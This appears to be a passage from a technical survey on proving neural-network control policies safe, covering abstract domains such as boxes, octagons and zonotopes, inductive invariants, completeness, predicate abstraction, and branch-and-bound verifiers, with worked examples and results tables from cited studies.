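A ReLU network with four hidden nodes computes this exactly, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The closed loop is

x′ = k(x − y) and y′ = k(x + y),

which rotates the state by 45 degrees and reduces its distance from the origin by 10%. Both variables start in [−0.5, 0.5], and a state is unsafe if |x| > 1.2. The policy is safe, since every start is within 0.71 of the origin and each step moves the state closer.

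Suppose that some box is an inductive invariant, with widths w₁ and w₂. One step spreads both x′ and y′ over intervals of width k(w₁ + w₂), and these must fit inside the box:

k(w₁ + w₂) ≤ w₁ and k(w₁ + w₂) ≤ w₂.

Adding the two conditions gives 2k(w₁ + w₂) ≤ w₁ + w₂. Since 2k is about 1.27, both widths must be zero, and a single point cannot contain the starting square. A box with an infinite width also fails, because both x′ and y′ become unbounded and the box would have to include unsafe values of x.

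An analysis that computes the smallest box at every step gets half-widths of 0.5, 0.64, 0.81, 1.03 and 1.31, and raises a false alarm at the fourth step. This is the wrapping effect, but the calculation with widths shows the stronger result that no search through the boxes could have succeeded.

Octagons do contain a proof. The regular octagon whose sides are all at distance 1 from the origin is

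|x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 and |x| + |y| ≤ √2.

A 45-degree rotation maps the octagon onto itself, and the shrinking then maps it inside itself. The octagon contains the starting square and no unsafe state. The ordinary iteration with joins finds a smaller octagon after one step, with |x| and |y| at most 0.64 and |x| + |y| at most 1.

Monniaux (2009), in *Automatic modular abstractions for template numerical constraints*, gives the same example without the shrinking. The state then always stays inside the square [−1, 1]², but the only box that is an inductive invariant is the whole plane. A true property that the domain can express may therefore have no proof within the domain.

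### Cruise control with three templates

The same problem arises with trained policies. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) introduced the template-polyhedra method for unlimited time mentioned earlier. Starting from the initial states X₀, the method computes a sequence of sets X₁, X₂, …, each a union of template polyhedra. For each polyhedron in the current set and each action, it applies the plant's equations to the states in it where the network chooses that action, then encloses the result in a new template polyhedron.

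The method places each face by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One such variable per ReLU indicates whether the node is active, so the program represents the network exactly. If the plant is linear, the analysis loses precision only when it encloses the result.

The method reports a proof when X_k lies inside X₀ ∪ … ∪ X_{k−1} and none of the sets contains an unsafe state. The union is then an inductive invariant, because each set leads to the next and the last one leads back into the union. If a set contains an unsafe state, the method stops without a verdict. It may also run forever.

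In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds the policy observes the gap and its own speed, then chooses to accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. A state is unsafe if there is no gap left. For the proofs, the leading car starts between 40 and 50 metres along the road, and the following car starts between 0 and 10 metres along it, travelling at 36 metres per second.

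Bacci and colleagues analyze one trained network with three templates. Boxes bound the two cars' positions separately, so the computed sets soon include states in which the cars have collided. Octagons also bound the difference between the positions, which excludes collisions from the sets. But both cars keep moving, so each new set lies further along the road than the earlier ones, and the analysis never reaches a fixed point.

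The third template has eight faces, which give upper and lower bounds on the gap, the relative speed, the leading car's speed and the following car's acceleration. It doesn't record where the cars are on the road. With this template, the sets eventually fall inside earlier ones, and the proof succeeds.

The study covered two other tasks, hitting a ball to keep it bouncing and balancing a pole on a cart. For the pole, the custom template forms an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity but leaves out the cart's position and speed. Each policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 nodes each, or 32 each for the ball. The table gives the number of policies proved safe within 300 seconds and averages over the successful proofs.

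| Task | Template | Proved safe | Steps until closure | Polyhedra in the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, observation errors up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, decisions every 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
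| Cart-pole, decisions every 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

Boxes and octagons both failed on cruise control and on every cart-pole policy. With observation errors, cruise-control proofs dropped from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a few policies remained safe, but their results do not establish this, because a failed proof may be a false alarm or a timeout, and the method never shows that a policy is unsafe.

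They also tried a simpler method, which first computes, from the network alone, the ranges of observations that lead to each action, and then uses these ranges in place of the network. It failed on every policy, including those for the bouncing ball.

### Does the domain lack a proof, or does the search miss it?

Boxes and octagons both failed on cruise control, but for different reasons. No finite union of boxes can be both invariant and safe if the policy keeps following the leading car, because both positions then grow without limit. In any finite union that contains such a run, at least one box must contain infinitely many of the run's states. That box has no upper limit on either position, so it also contains unsafe states where the following car is ahead of the leading one.

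The octagon domain, by contrast, contains the cruise-control proof. Every face of the custom template bounds either one variable or the difference between two, which are directions an octagon also has. Monniaux defines octagons as a template whose bounds may be infinite, and under this definition every polyhedron in a successful proof is an octagon with some infinite bounds. The octagon transformer can also confirm the proof, because the smallest octagon around a set always lies inside the smallest custom polyhedron around the same set. The analysis doesn't find the proof because it starts from bounded positions and always computes the tightest octagon, so it never drops the bounds on the cars' positions. The same applies to cart-pole, whose template also uses only octagon directions. A widening that drops the growing position bounds might have found these proofs, but Bacci and colleagues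 report no such experiment.

A failure to prove safety can thus have four causes. The property may be false. The domain may contain no adequate element. It may contain one that the abstract transformer is too imprecise to confirm. Or the transformer could confirm it, but the search never tries it. The examples so far include all four:

| Example | Is the policy safe? | Does the domain contain an invariant that proves it? | Can the transformer confirm it? | Does the search find it? |
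|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall robot that holds each speed for 2 s | no | – | – | – |
| Rotation loop, boxes | yes | no | – | – |
| Halving loop, interval arithmetic | yes | yes | no | – |
| Cruise control, octagons | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rotation loop, octagons | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The cruise-control row refers to policies that the custom template proved safe.

Only the second row describes a limit of the domain, but the analyser reports "unknown" for that row and the next two alike. The distinction also applies to single decisions. In the two-action example, the zonotope domain contained an element that proved the property, and the result depended on which ReLU rule the analysis used.

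### Three objections to the claim

One objection is that splitting lets boxes prove things that a single box cannot. For the halving loop, splitting made the transformer more precise but left the invariant unchanged, since [−1, 1] was already in the domain. For the rotation loop, splitting has to enlarge the domain, because the invariant must now be a union of boxes. Five boxes centred at the origin are enough, with these half-widths in x and y:

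(1, 0.48), (0.88, 0.67), (0.75, 0.75), (0.67, 0.88) and (0.48, 1).

Their union contains every point within 1 of the origin and no point further than 1.11 away. One step shrinks the largest distance to just under 1, so the state stays in the union. But an analysis that encloses the image of each box in a new box cannot confirm this. For example, the smallest box containing the image of the first box is a square of half-width 0.94, whose corners lie outside the union. The analysis would have to cut the boxes into smaller pieces before applying the rule.

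Splitting does not always help. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) considers a rotation whose angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn. A point that starts at distance 1 from the origin comes arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle. The whole plane is the only invariant that is a finite union of polyhedra. The circle is also an invariant, but describing it takes a quadratic equation.

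The claim also holds for proofs over a bounded horizon, as long as the domain includes lists of boxes, one for each step. Box analysis proves the rotation loop safe for three steps, since the half-width after three steps is only 1.03, even though no box is an invariant. The proof is the list of boxes for those steps. If the state also includes a step counter, this list is an invariant of the extended loop up to the horizon.

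A harder case is the method from the previous section that encloses the set only every second step. Two steps of the rotation loop take the starting square to [−0.41, 0.41]², which lies inside the starting square. After the first of those steps, the state is within [−0.64, 0.64]², so it is safe then too. This proves safety for all time using only boxes, even though no box is an invariant of the loop. The invariant behind the proof is the starting square together with its exact image after one step, a tilted square that the box domain cannot describe. The analysis doesn't need to describe the tilted square because it handles both steps at once.

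This invalidates the second step of the opening argument, because an analyser can use a set without storing it as an element of the domain. The claim holds only if "domain" covers everything the certificate may contain, including lists, unions and several steps treated as one.

With widening, an analysis can miss a proof even when its domain contains one. Plain widening failed in this way for the wall robot starting in [2, 6]. The same analysis finds the invariant at once for the larger starting set [1, 6], so narrowing the starting set makes the result worse here.

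Monniaux gives a similar example with a counter that runs from 0 to 42 and then starts again. When it starts at 0, widening overshoots and the analysis cannot prove that the counter stays below 1,000, but the same analysis succeeds when the counter may start anywhere from 0 to 42.

He also shows that analysis in a richer domain can prove less. In one program, a variable i is always 0 or 1, and a second variable j counts how long i has been 0 but never affects i. Interval analysis of i alone can find its exact range. Polyhedra can describe every box, so the polyhedral domain contains the same proof, but the standard widening for polyhedra returns only i ≥ 0 and j ≥ 0. It loses the upper bound on i because, in each round, that bound is part of a sloping face that also involves j, and widening discards faces that change between rounds.

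### Searches that cannot miss a proof

Some searches always find an adequate element if one exists. The simplest works on domains in which no sequence of elements can grow forever, such as boxes whose bounds come from a fixed finite list. On these domains, the search can repeatedly apply the best rule for a whole step without widening. Ranzato shows that if the property is an element of the domain, the search ends by either finding the smallest adequate invariant or correctly determining that the domain has none.

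Ordinary intervals can grow forever, but the analysis can solve for their bounds directly. For the wall robot, consider intervals [l, 6] with l between 1 and 2. One step moves the lower end to 0.5l + 0.5. The interval is invariant only if this new lower end is at least l, which means l ≤ 1, so the smallest invariant interval is [1, 6].

The same approach works in principle for any template. The unknowns are the bounds c, and the condition is that every state with Tx ≤ c moves to a state that satisfies the same inequalities. If the loop and the template use only polynomial formulas, quantifier elimination decides whether suitable bounds exist by turning this statement about all states into an equivalent condition on c alone. Monniaux notes that the result extends to polyhedra with any fixed number of faces. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so in theory the method applies to a loop with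 a ReLU policy and a polynomial plant, but it scales poorly in practice. Monniaux considers policy iteration, which solves a sequence of simpler systems of equations, the most scalable of the exact methods.

If the number of faces has no limit, nobody knows an algorithm that decides whether a suitable polyhedron exists, even for linear programs. Researchers call the general question the Monniaux problem. Monniaux proved that it is undecidable for convex polyhedra if the program may also test a quadratic condition. His proof takes an arbitrary counter machine and adds a point that moves along a parabola, one position per step. The combined program continues only from points on the parabola, and any point below it leads to an error. If the machine halts, the program visits finitely many points, and the smallest polyhedron containing them is a suitable invariant, because its other points lie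 above the parabola, where the program cannot continue. If the machine runs forever, every polyhedron that contains all the visited points also contains points below the parabola. A suitable invariant therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide.

Fijalkow and colleagues proved undecidability for finite unions of polyhedra, even for a program that only applies one of two fixed linear maps at each step. With only one map, an algorithm can decide whether a closed invariant of this kind exists. Monniaux had hoped such results would justify decades of research on heuristics like widening, and for unions of polyhedra they do. For simpler domains, the analysis may miss a proof just because its search is weak.

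### Completeness

A domain is complete for a step F if describing the input approximately never makes the description of the output worse:

α(F(X)) = α(F(γ(α(X)))) for every set X.

Boxes are not complete for the rotation loop. One step turns the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1 into an upright square with half-width 0.64, which is a box. But the smallest box around the diamond is [−1, 1]², and one step from there reaches x = 1.27.

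Octagons are complete for this loop. Bounding x′ exactly requires a bound on x − y, and bounding y′ exactly requires one on x + y. Similarly, x′ + y′ depends only on x, and x′ − y′ only on y. Octagons keep bounds on x, y, x + y and x − y, so no step needs information that the domain has discarded.

Roberto Giacobazzi, Francesco Ranzato and Francesca Scozzari showed in 2000 how to make a domain complete with the least possible refinement, under a continuity condition that closed loops satisfy. For each set in the domain, the construction adds the largest set that F maps into it, then repeats the step with the new sets. If the domain starts as boxes, the constraint x ≤ c adds x − y ≤ c/k, and y ≤ c adds x + y ≤ c/k. Together with the constraints of opposite sign, this gives four new directions. Repeating the step on these gives only directions that are already present, so the construction stops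 at octagons.

The refinement does not always stop so soon. If the angle of rotation is not a rational fraction of a full turn, each round adds new directions and no finite template is complete. For a ReLU network, the set of states that lead to x′ ≤ c is generally a union of polyhedra, with up to one for each pattern of active nodes, so the least complete refinement can be far too large to use.

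A proof also does not need completeness. A regular octagon with its sides at distance 1 from its center has its corners at distance 1.08. If one step of the loop rotates the octagon about its center and shrinks every distance by 10%, the corners end up at distance 0.97, inside the original octagon whatever the angle of rotation. This octagon is therefore enough to prove the loop safe, even though octagons are not complete for most angles.

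Ranzato identifies a kind of completeness in which the least fixpoint of G equals α(R), the smallest description of the reachable set. It holds exactly when every true safety property that the domain can state has a proof in the domain. Boxes are not complete in this sense for the rotation loop, where α(R) is the box with half-width 0.64 but the least fixpoint among the boxes is the whole plane.

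In 2021 Roberto Bruni and colleagues introduced local completeness, which requires the equation for F to hold only for the set X that the analysis has reached. In the rotation loop, boxes are locally complete at the starting square, since it is itself a box. They first fail to be locally complete one step later, when the true set is a tilted square. The next true set has half-width 0.41, but box analysis gives 0.81. The domain therefore first loses information that matters three steps before the false alarm.

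*Local Completeness Logic on Kleene Algebra with Tests* (Milanese and Ranzato, 2022) explains that the resulting program logic takes an abstract domain as a parameter and can prove a program either correct or incorrect. A derivation produces a set Q of results that really occur, while γ(α(Q)) contains every result that can occur. If Q includes a result that violates the property being checked, the program has a real error. If it doesn't, and the domain can represent the property exactly, everything in γ(α(Q)) satisfies the property, so the program is correct. The logic therefore raises no false alarms, but a derivation is possible only where the domain is locally complete. Where it isn't, the failed condition can guide a repair of the domain. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives an example in which an analysis wrongly warns that a variable may be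 nonzero at one point in a program, and uses the failure of local completeness to refine the domain.

### Other languages for proofs

Engineers can also prove safety without an abstract domain. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a common pattern in which a proof rule lists conditions on a function of the state, and any function that meets them is a certificate that the property holds. A Lyapunov function proves stability. It has its minimum at the equilibrium and decreases along every nearby trajectory. A barrier certificate proves safety. In one common form, it is a function B with three properties:

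- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 after one step.

The set where B ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant, so a barrier certificate is also a proof by inductive invariant. For the rotation loop, B(x, y) = x² + y² − 1 works, because one step multiplies x² + y² by 0.81. The same calculation shows that x² + y² is a Lyapunov function, so the state approaches the origin. This argument holds for any angle of rotation, including those for which no finite template is complete.

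The choice of functions restricts the possible proofs just as a domain does. If an engineer allows only quadratic functions, the search can find discs and ellipses but not octagons. Abate trains a neural network on sampled states to be the certificate, then uses a logical solver to check the conditions for all states. He notes that researchers have found many conditions that are sufficient for a property, but have less often studied whether a certificate must exist whenever the property holds, which is the question of completeness.

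Differential dynamic logic is a much more expressive language. Its formulas describe programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations, and a person can prove them in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses it in VerSAILLE, which derives a requirement for the network from a proof about the plant. One of the paper's examples is also cruise control. Its model contains only the gap, the relative speed and the relative acceleration, not the absolute positions that made the octagon analysis fail.

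The proof covers an envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions. Full braking is always allowed, and other accelerations are allowed only under stated conditions. A suitable invariant for such a rule says that the gap g is larger than the stopping distance. If v is the speed at which the car is closing in and b is its strongest braking, this is

g > v²/(2b).

Under full braking, g − v²/(2b) stays constant, so the inequality remains true. Other actions are safe if the inequality will still hold until the next decision. The states that satisfy the inequality are bounded by a parabola, which octagons can only approximate. The remaining step is to check that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant, which is a step-wise property. This property can involve polynomials, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so Teuber and colleagues built a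 tool called Mosaic (unrelated to Bacci and Parker's MOSAIC) to divide the check into simpler queries.

In this approach, the invariant can come from a person or the control theory literature rather than from a search through a fixed domain. The richer language can express proofs that boxes and octagons cannot, but someone has to find those proofs first.

Making the language rich enough to express every proof does not solve this problem. Monniaux considers a language of arithmetic formulas that can describe the reachable states of any integer program exactly. This language contains a proof for every safe program, so deciding whether it contains a proof for a given program is the same as deciding whether that program is safe, which no algorithm can do in general. No algorithm can even check in general whether a given formula in this language is an inductive invariant.

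## Choosing and refining the domain

An engineer has to choose a domain before knowing which facts the proof will need. Some features of the system can help guide the choice, such as the shape of the regions in which the policy chooses each action, or how strongly the state variables influence each other. If the proof fails, a tool can split sets, add conditions to the domain or apply more precise rules.

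### Boxes or zonotopes for a decision tree

König and colleagues built VESPA, which verifies policies stored as decision trees using either boxes or zonotopes. A decision tree compares one state variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. The states that lead to a given leaf therefore form a box. To compute one step of the closed loop, VESPA splits each current set along the leaf boundaries, so the policy chooses a single action throughout each piece, and then applies the plant to each piece.

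The cut is exact with boxes, because the intersection of two boxes is a box. But boxes usually lose precision in the plant, since a box keeps no relation between variables. With zonotopes, an affine step of the plant is exact but the cut is not. For example, the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1 is a zonotope, but the part of it that passes a tree's test x ≥ 0.5 is a triangle. A triangle has no centre of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope, and VESPA has to enclose it in one with at least twice its area.

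König and colleagues verify two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar it drives an underpowered car out of a valley by swinging back and forth. They use boxes for CartPole because its policies switch actions often, so the cuts matter most. They use zonotopes for MountainCar because its position and velocity depend strongly on each other. (The slope of the valley enters through a cosine, so the plant's step is not fully affine and zonotopes lose something there too.)

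The argument is plausible, but it is based on the structure of the tasks. The paper does not report any runs of CartPole with zonotopes or MountainCar with boxes, so it does not show how much the choice of domain matters.

It does measure how precise the boxes are on CartPole. König and colleagues drew 18,581 boxes from their verification runs, applied one step to each and compared the result with the smallest box around the true image. The median excess was at most 0.02% of the image's width in any dimension. This comparison leaves out the wrapping effect, because even the smallest box around an image can contain many states that the loop never reaches. In the spiralling loop described earlier, the boxes grew by 13% at every step even though their excess by this measure would be zero.

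A second experiment suggests that the losses do accumulate. For 18 CartPole policies, König and colleagues took the part of the starting box that led to the first apparent violation, cut it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each separately. In 16 of 21 cases, none of the smaller boxes produced an apparent violation up to and including the step of the original one, so the original alarm at that step was false.

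False alarms were rarer on MountainCar. In a test with six policies, 2,737 starting regions had no proof. Simulation found a run that missed the goal in 2,698 of them, so at most 39 were false alarms.

### What VESPA proved

When verification fails, VESPA traces the violating sets back to earlier states, trains the policy further from those states, and verifies it again. A control version runs the same loop but trains only from ordinary starting states.

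On CartPole, the aim was to prove that the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track for 200 steps. The initial policies were verified for 63.8 steps on average. VESPA raised this to at least 92.7, and the control version to at least 85.2. No run reached 200, and 40 of VESPA's 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. Each cut can divide a set into as many pieces as the tree has leaves, and the next step may cut every piece again. VESPA drops a set if another set with the same action contains it, which loses nothing, but it never merges two sets into a larger one. Merging would save memory but lose precision.

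The longer CartPole proofs also came with a drop in mean return (the average total reward per episode) from 496 to 423 out of 500.

On MountainCar, the property to prove was that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. None of the 12 initial policies had a proof of this. VESPA divided the starting interval into 16,384 parts and verified each separately. After at most five rounds of training, it had a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the control version. The mean return rose from 84 to 92.

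The experiments also show that a high return is weak evidence of safety. König and colleagues selected six CartPole trees whose average return was at least 490 out of 500. The reward in this task measures safety directly, since the policy earns a point for every step until it fails. Even so, none of the trees was verified for 200 steps, and one was verified for only 27. Some of these results may be due to false alarms or lack of memory, but simulation found real failures in two trees, including the one that failed from 12 of 10⁸ starting states. An average over a thousand episodes would probably miss such a rare failure. A proof with a short horizon would probably miss it too, since all six trees pass for the 10 steps that an earlier study had verified.

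### Choosing a domain for each part of the input

VESPA's users choose one domain for the whole task. Charon, the 2019 tool by Anderson and colleagues, chooses a new one for each part of the input set. It verifies single decisions, namely that a classifier gives every input in a region the same label K. Let the margin F(x) be the score of K minus the highest score of any other label. For each region, Charon proceeds as follows:

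1. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, looking for the input x* with the smallest margin. If F(x*) ≤ 0, the property is false and the tool stops.
2. Otherwise it chooses a domain and tries to prove the property for the whole region.
3. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two and starts again on each part.

Even when the search finds no counterexample, a very small margin at x* suggests that the proof needs a precise domain. Charon uses four numbers to choose between boxes and zonotopes, set how many elements the analysis may keep separate, and decide where to cut the region: the margin at x*, the size of the gradient there, the distance from x* to the centre of the region, and the region's average width. Anderson and colleagues tuned the decision rule automatically on 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network, using Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning parameters when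 each trial takes a lot of computation.

They illustrate the loop with a network that computes "exclusive or". The hidden nodes are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the margin for the answer 1 is

2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1.

The task is to prove that the answer is 1 whenever both inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In the illustration, a single zonotope fails to prove this, so Charon cuts the region at x₁ = 0.5. A zonotope is then enough to prove the property on the left half. The right half needs another cut at x₂ = 0.42, after which boxes are enough for the lower part and a zonotope for the upper part.

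As with the two-action network from the same paper, DeepZ's ReLU rule makes the splitting unnecessary. Its upper line for h₂ is 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.2. Substituting this line into the margin gives a lower bound of 0.2 over the whole region, which is the true minimum.

Gradient descent may miss a counterexample, so the loop as described might run forever. Anderson and colleagues therefore let Charon stop as soon as it finds an input whose margin is at most some small δ > 0. This guarantees termination because repeated cuts make the regions arbitrarily small, and the computed output sets shrink in proportion. Eventually the set for a region is so small that if the margin at x* is above δ, the margin is positive throughout the set, and the proof succeeds. A "proved" verdict is still always correct, but a reported counterexample may satisfy the property by a margin of up to δ. The loop can also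 take a very long time to finish, since halving the range of each of n inputs just once produces 2ⁿ regions.

In a 2019 evaluation on 602 robustness problems for image classifiers, Charon solved 59.7% more than AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes and 84.7% more than AI2 with one. On the 585 problems that ReluVal and Reluplex could also handle, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, which uses linear expressions and a fixed splitting rule, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon found counterexamples to 123 of these problems, Reluplex to one, and ReluVal to none.

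These results support the search for counterexamples more clearly than the learned choice of domain. The evidence for learning is that ReluVal solved only 35% to 70% of the robust cases that Charon solved. But ReluVal also uses a different domain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

### A domain made of yes-or-no conditions

Boxes and zonotopes have a fixed shape, whereas predicate abstraction lets the user build the domain from conditions on the state, such as x ≤ 5 or y ≥ z. An abstract state marks each condition as true or false and represents all the concrete states that match. With k conditions there are at most 2ᵏ abstract states, and an abstract element is any set of them. The domain can therefore describe sets with holes or several separate parts, but only if their boundaries follow the chosen conditions.

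Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to neural policies. For two abstract states A and B and an action a, a solver has to decide whether

some real state s in A satisfies π(s) = a, and a can lead from s into B.

For each pair of abstract states A and B, a solver checks whether one decision by the policy can take the system from a state in A to a state in B. If so, the abstract model contains a transition from A to B. If no path in this model leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for all time, because the reachable abstract states together form an inductive invariant. Each check involves only one decision, so the solver needs only one copy of the network, whereas checking a path of n steps directly would take n copies.

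The checks still take a lot of computation, because every ReLU adds a choice between two cases. Vinzent's dissertation abstract of the same title (2022) explains how to avoid many of these checks. A faster check is whether the policy ever chooses a in A. If it never does, no transition from A under a needs checking. The state variables in these problems are bounded integers, but the method first treats them as real numbers so that it can use a solver specialised in neural networks. If there is no solution in real numbers, there is none in integers. If the solver returns a fractional value such as x = 2.5, the method repeats the check once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3.

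With few conditions, each check is slow because each abstract state covers a large region of network inputs. Adding many conditions shrinks these regions but makes the number of abstract states explode, which also increases the running time. In the 2022 experiments, where the researchers supplied the conditions by hand, the method was often feasible only when the number of conditions fell within a narrow range.

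### Adding conditions after a false alarm

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice of conditions with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which starts with a very coarse model and looks for an abstract path to an unsafe state. If there is no such path, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm tries to follow the same sequence of actions from a real starting state. If it can, and the policy chooses those actions, the policy is unsafe. If not, the path is a false alarm, and the algorithm adds conditions to exclude it.

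Sometimes the actions could not produce the path even if the policy chose them. The algorithm then traces the failed condition backwards. For example, if x ≥ 8 matters after an action that adds 1 to x, then x ≥ 7 matters before it.

In other cases, the actions could produce the path, but the policy would choose a different action at some step. For example, suppose a robot is at the edge of a road, and a switch y has a fixed setting from 0 to 3. The policy waits if y = 0 and drives onto the road if y ≥ 1. The robot starts with y = 0, and being on the road is unsafe. If the only condition in the domain is whether the robot is on the road, the abstract state "off the road" includes all four settings of the switch. This state has a transition to "on the road" because the policy drives when y ≥ 1. The actual robot has y = 0 and waits, so this is a false alarm.

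The algorithm can add a condition that separates the robot's actual state from the witness, the state that justified the abstract transition. Vinzent and colleagues call this witness splitting. Here the algorithm adds y < 2. The false alarm then returns with y = 1 as the witness, so the algorithm adds y < 1. The robot's abstract state now contains only y = 0, where the policy waits, and the proof succeeds. The policy's decision changes between 0 and 1, but the first condition was at 2 because the algorithm places the condition using the witness, without access to the decision boundary.

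An alternative, concretization exclusion, separates the robot's actual state from all other states. In the example, this immediately adds y ≥ 1, but in general it can add as many as two conditions for each variable.

Vinzent and colleagues (2023) prove that the loop always ends with a correct verdict. Each round separates at least two real states that the previous model had grouped together, and a system with bounded integer variables has finitely many states. In the worst case, the algorithm could create a separate abstract state for every real one.

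The tests used planning tasks and policies with two hidden layers. The table gives the results for witness splitting, with times in seconds and a limit of 12 hours (43,200 seconds). In the "cost-aware" versions, the policy's input also includes the total cost of its moves so far.

| Task | 16 nodes per layer | 32 nodes per layer | 64 nodes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 | safe, 13 | safe, 82 |
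| 6 blocks | safe, 255 | safe, 281 | safe, 5,934 |
| 8 blocks | safe, 29,156 | time limit | time limit |
| 8-puzzle | unsafe, 281 | safe, 39,868 | safe, 42,286 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 370 | safe, 604 | safe, 25,082 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 2,413 | safe, 1,324 | time limit |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware | unsafe, 169 | time limit | time limit |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | unsafe, 8,039 | time limit | time limit |
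| Transport | unsafe, 1 | unsafe, 64 | unsafe, 1 |

The method proved 14 policies safe and six unsafe, and left seven undecided. Most proofs used fewer than 45 conditions, though the two for the 8-puzzle used more than 120. When exploring the abstract model, the algorithm favours abstract states that resemble the unsafe ones. Without this heuristic, it solved seven fewer problems, and one of the 6-block proofs took 3,660 seconds instead of 281.

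Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the policies for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. It found violations faster in three cases but did not prove any policy safe. A later study by the same group reports that the 8-puzzle policies never reach the goal, which makes the slow proofs for those policies less useful.

Witness splitting adds a condition for every variable in which the two states differ, whether or not that variable influences the policy. If the two states in the robot example also differed in cargo colour, the algorithm would add a useless condition on colour. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a solver to find variables that can change without affecting the decision at the witness, and adds conditions only for the others. This sometimes made verification faster, but no version was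 best overall. The probabilistic method of Vinzent and colleagues (2026) uses the same kind of refinement loop.

### Replacing the network with trees

Predicate abstraction works with any type of policy for which a solver can check the transitions. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, apply it to tree ensembles, which score each action by adding up the outputs of several decision trees. They use Veritas, a solver built for such ensembles.

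Veritas accepts only box constraints on the input, so it cannot directly express a condition such as y − x = 3, which relates two variables. Jain and colleagues encode such conditions by adding trees to the ensemble. To check whether the policy chooses action a in some state where y − x = 3, they add trees that subtract a large penalty from the score of a wherever the condition is false, so a can have the highest score only where it is true. For integers, the encoding lists every combination of values that violates the condition, so it is practical only when the condition involves few variables.

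The ensembles were trained to imitate neural policies, and in most tasks they performed about as well as the networks. Verification was usually orders of magnitude faster. Some ensembles were proved safe within seconds, while the proof for the original network did not finish in 12 hours. nuXmv was much more competitive with predicate abstraction on tree ensembles than on networks, and with some settings it was faster.

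One of the tasks extends an earlier step-wise check of a small robot. The earlier check covered only whether the robot drives forward when a wall is directly ahead. The new task is to verify whether the robot ever hits a wall that starts K steps away. For a safe neural policy, the verification time did not grow with K. The refinement found a short reason for safety that does not depend on K.

A proof for the ensemble does not apply to the network that the ensemble imitates. In this task, the ensembles trained on an unsafe network were safe because they turned away at the last step, which Jain and colleagues call a coincidence.

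### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers for single decisions keep the same domain throughout and refine the analysis by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. They first compute a fast bound over the whole input set. If it is too loose, they split the problem into branches, bound each one, and continue until every branch is proved or one produces a counterexample. The branches can be smaller input regions, as in Charon, or the two cases of an unstable ReLU.

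The DeepPoly example from the section on domains shows both. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and computes

x₃ = x₁ + x₂, x₄ = x₁ − x₂ and y = ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(x₄).

Linear bounds gave y ≤ 3, but the true maximum is 2. Let the property be y < 2.5. Splitting on the sign of x₃ gives two branches:

- If x₃ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 2, so y ≤ 2 and the branch is finished.
- If x₃ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x₃, but the triangle for the second still allows y = 3.

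The second branch therefore needs another split, on the sign of x₄. If x₄ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, and if x₄ ≤ 0, then y = x₃ ≤ 2. The proof uses three cases rather than four because the first branch doesn't require this split. Splitting the range of x₂ into quarters instead also works, giving y ≤ 2.4, but splitting it into halves gives only y ≤ 2.67, which is not enough.

For ReLU networks, branch and bound in exact arithmetic can always decide whether the property holds, because fixing the sign of every unstable node leaves only a linear program, but n unstable nodes can give 2ⁿ branches.

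Adding up the outputs of several copies of the network above is enough to produce the exponential growth. With m copies, each with its own two inputs, the true maximum of the total is 2m, and the task is to prove that the total stays below 2m + 0.5. An unresolved copy can contribute 3 instead of 2, which puts the total over the limit even if every other copy contributes only 2. The proof therefore has to cover every combination of the three cases for each copy, which takes at least 3ᵐ branches. With 20 copies, the network has only 40 hidden nodes, but the proof needs about 3.5 billion branches.

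Tools reduce the number of branches by splitting first on the nodes that loosen the bound most. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that bring each branch's constraints into the linear bounds.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

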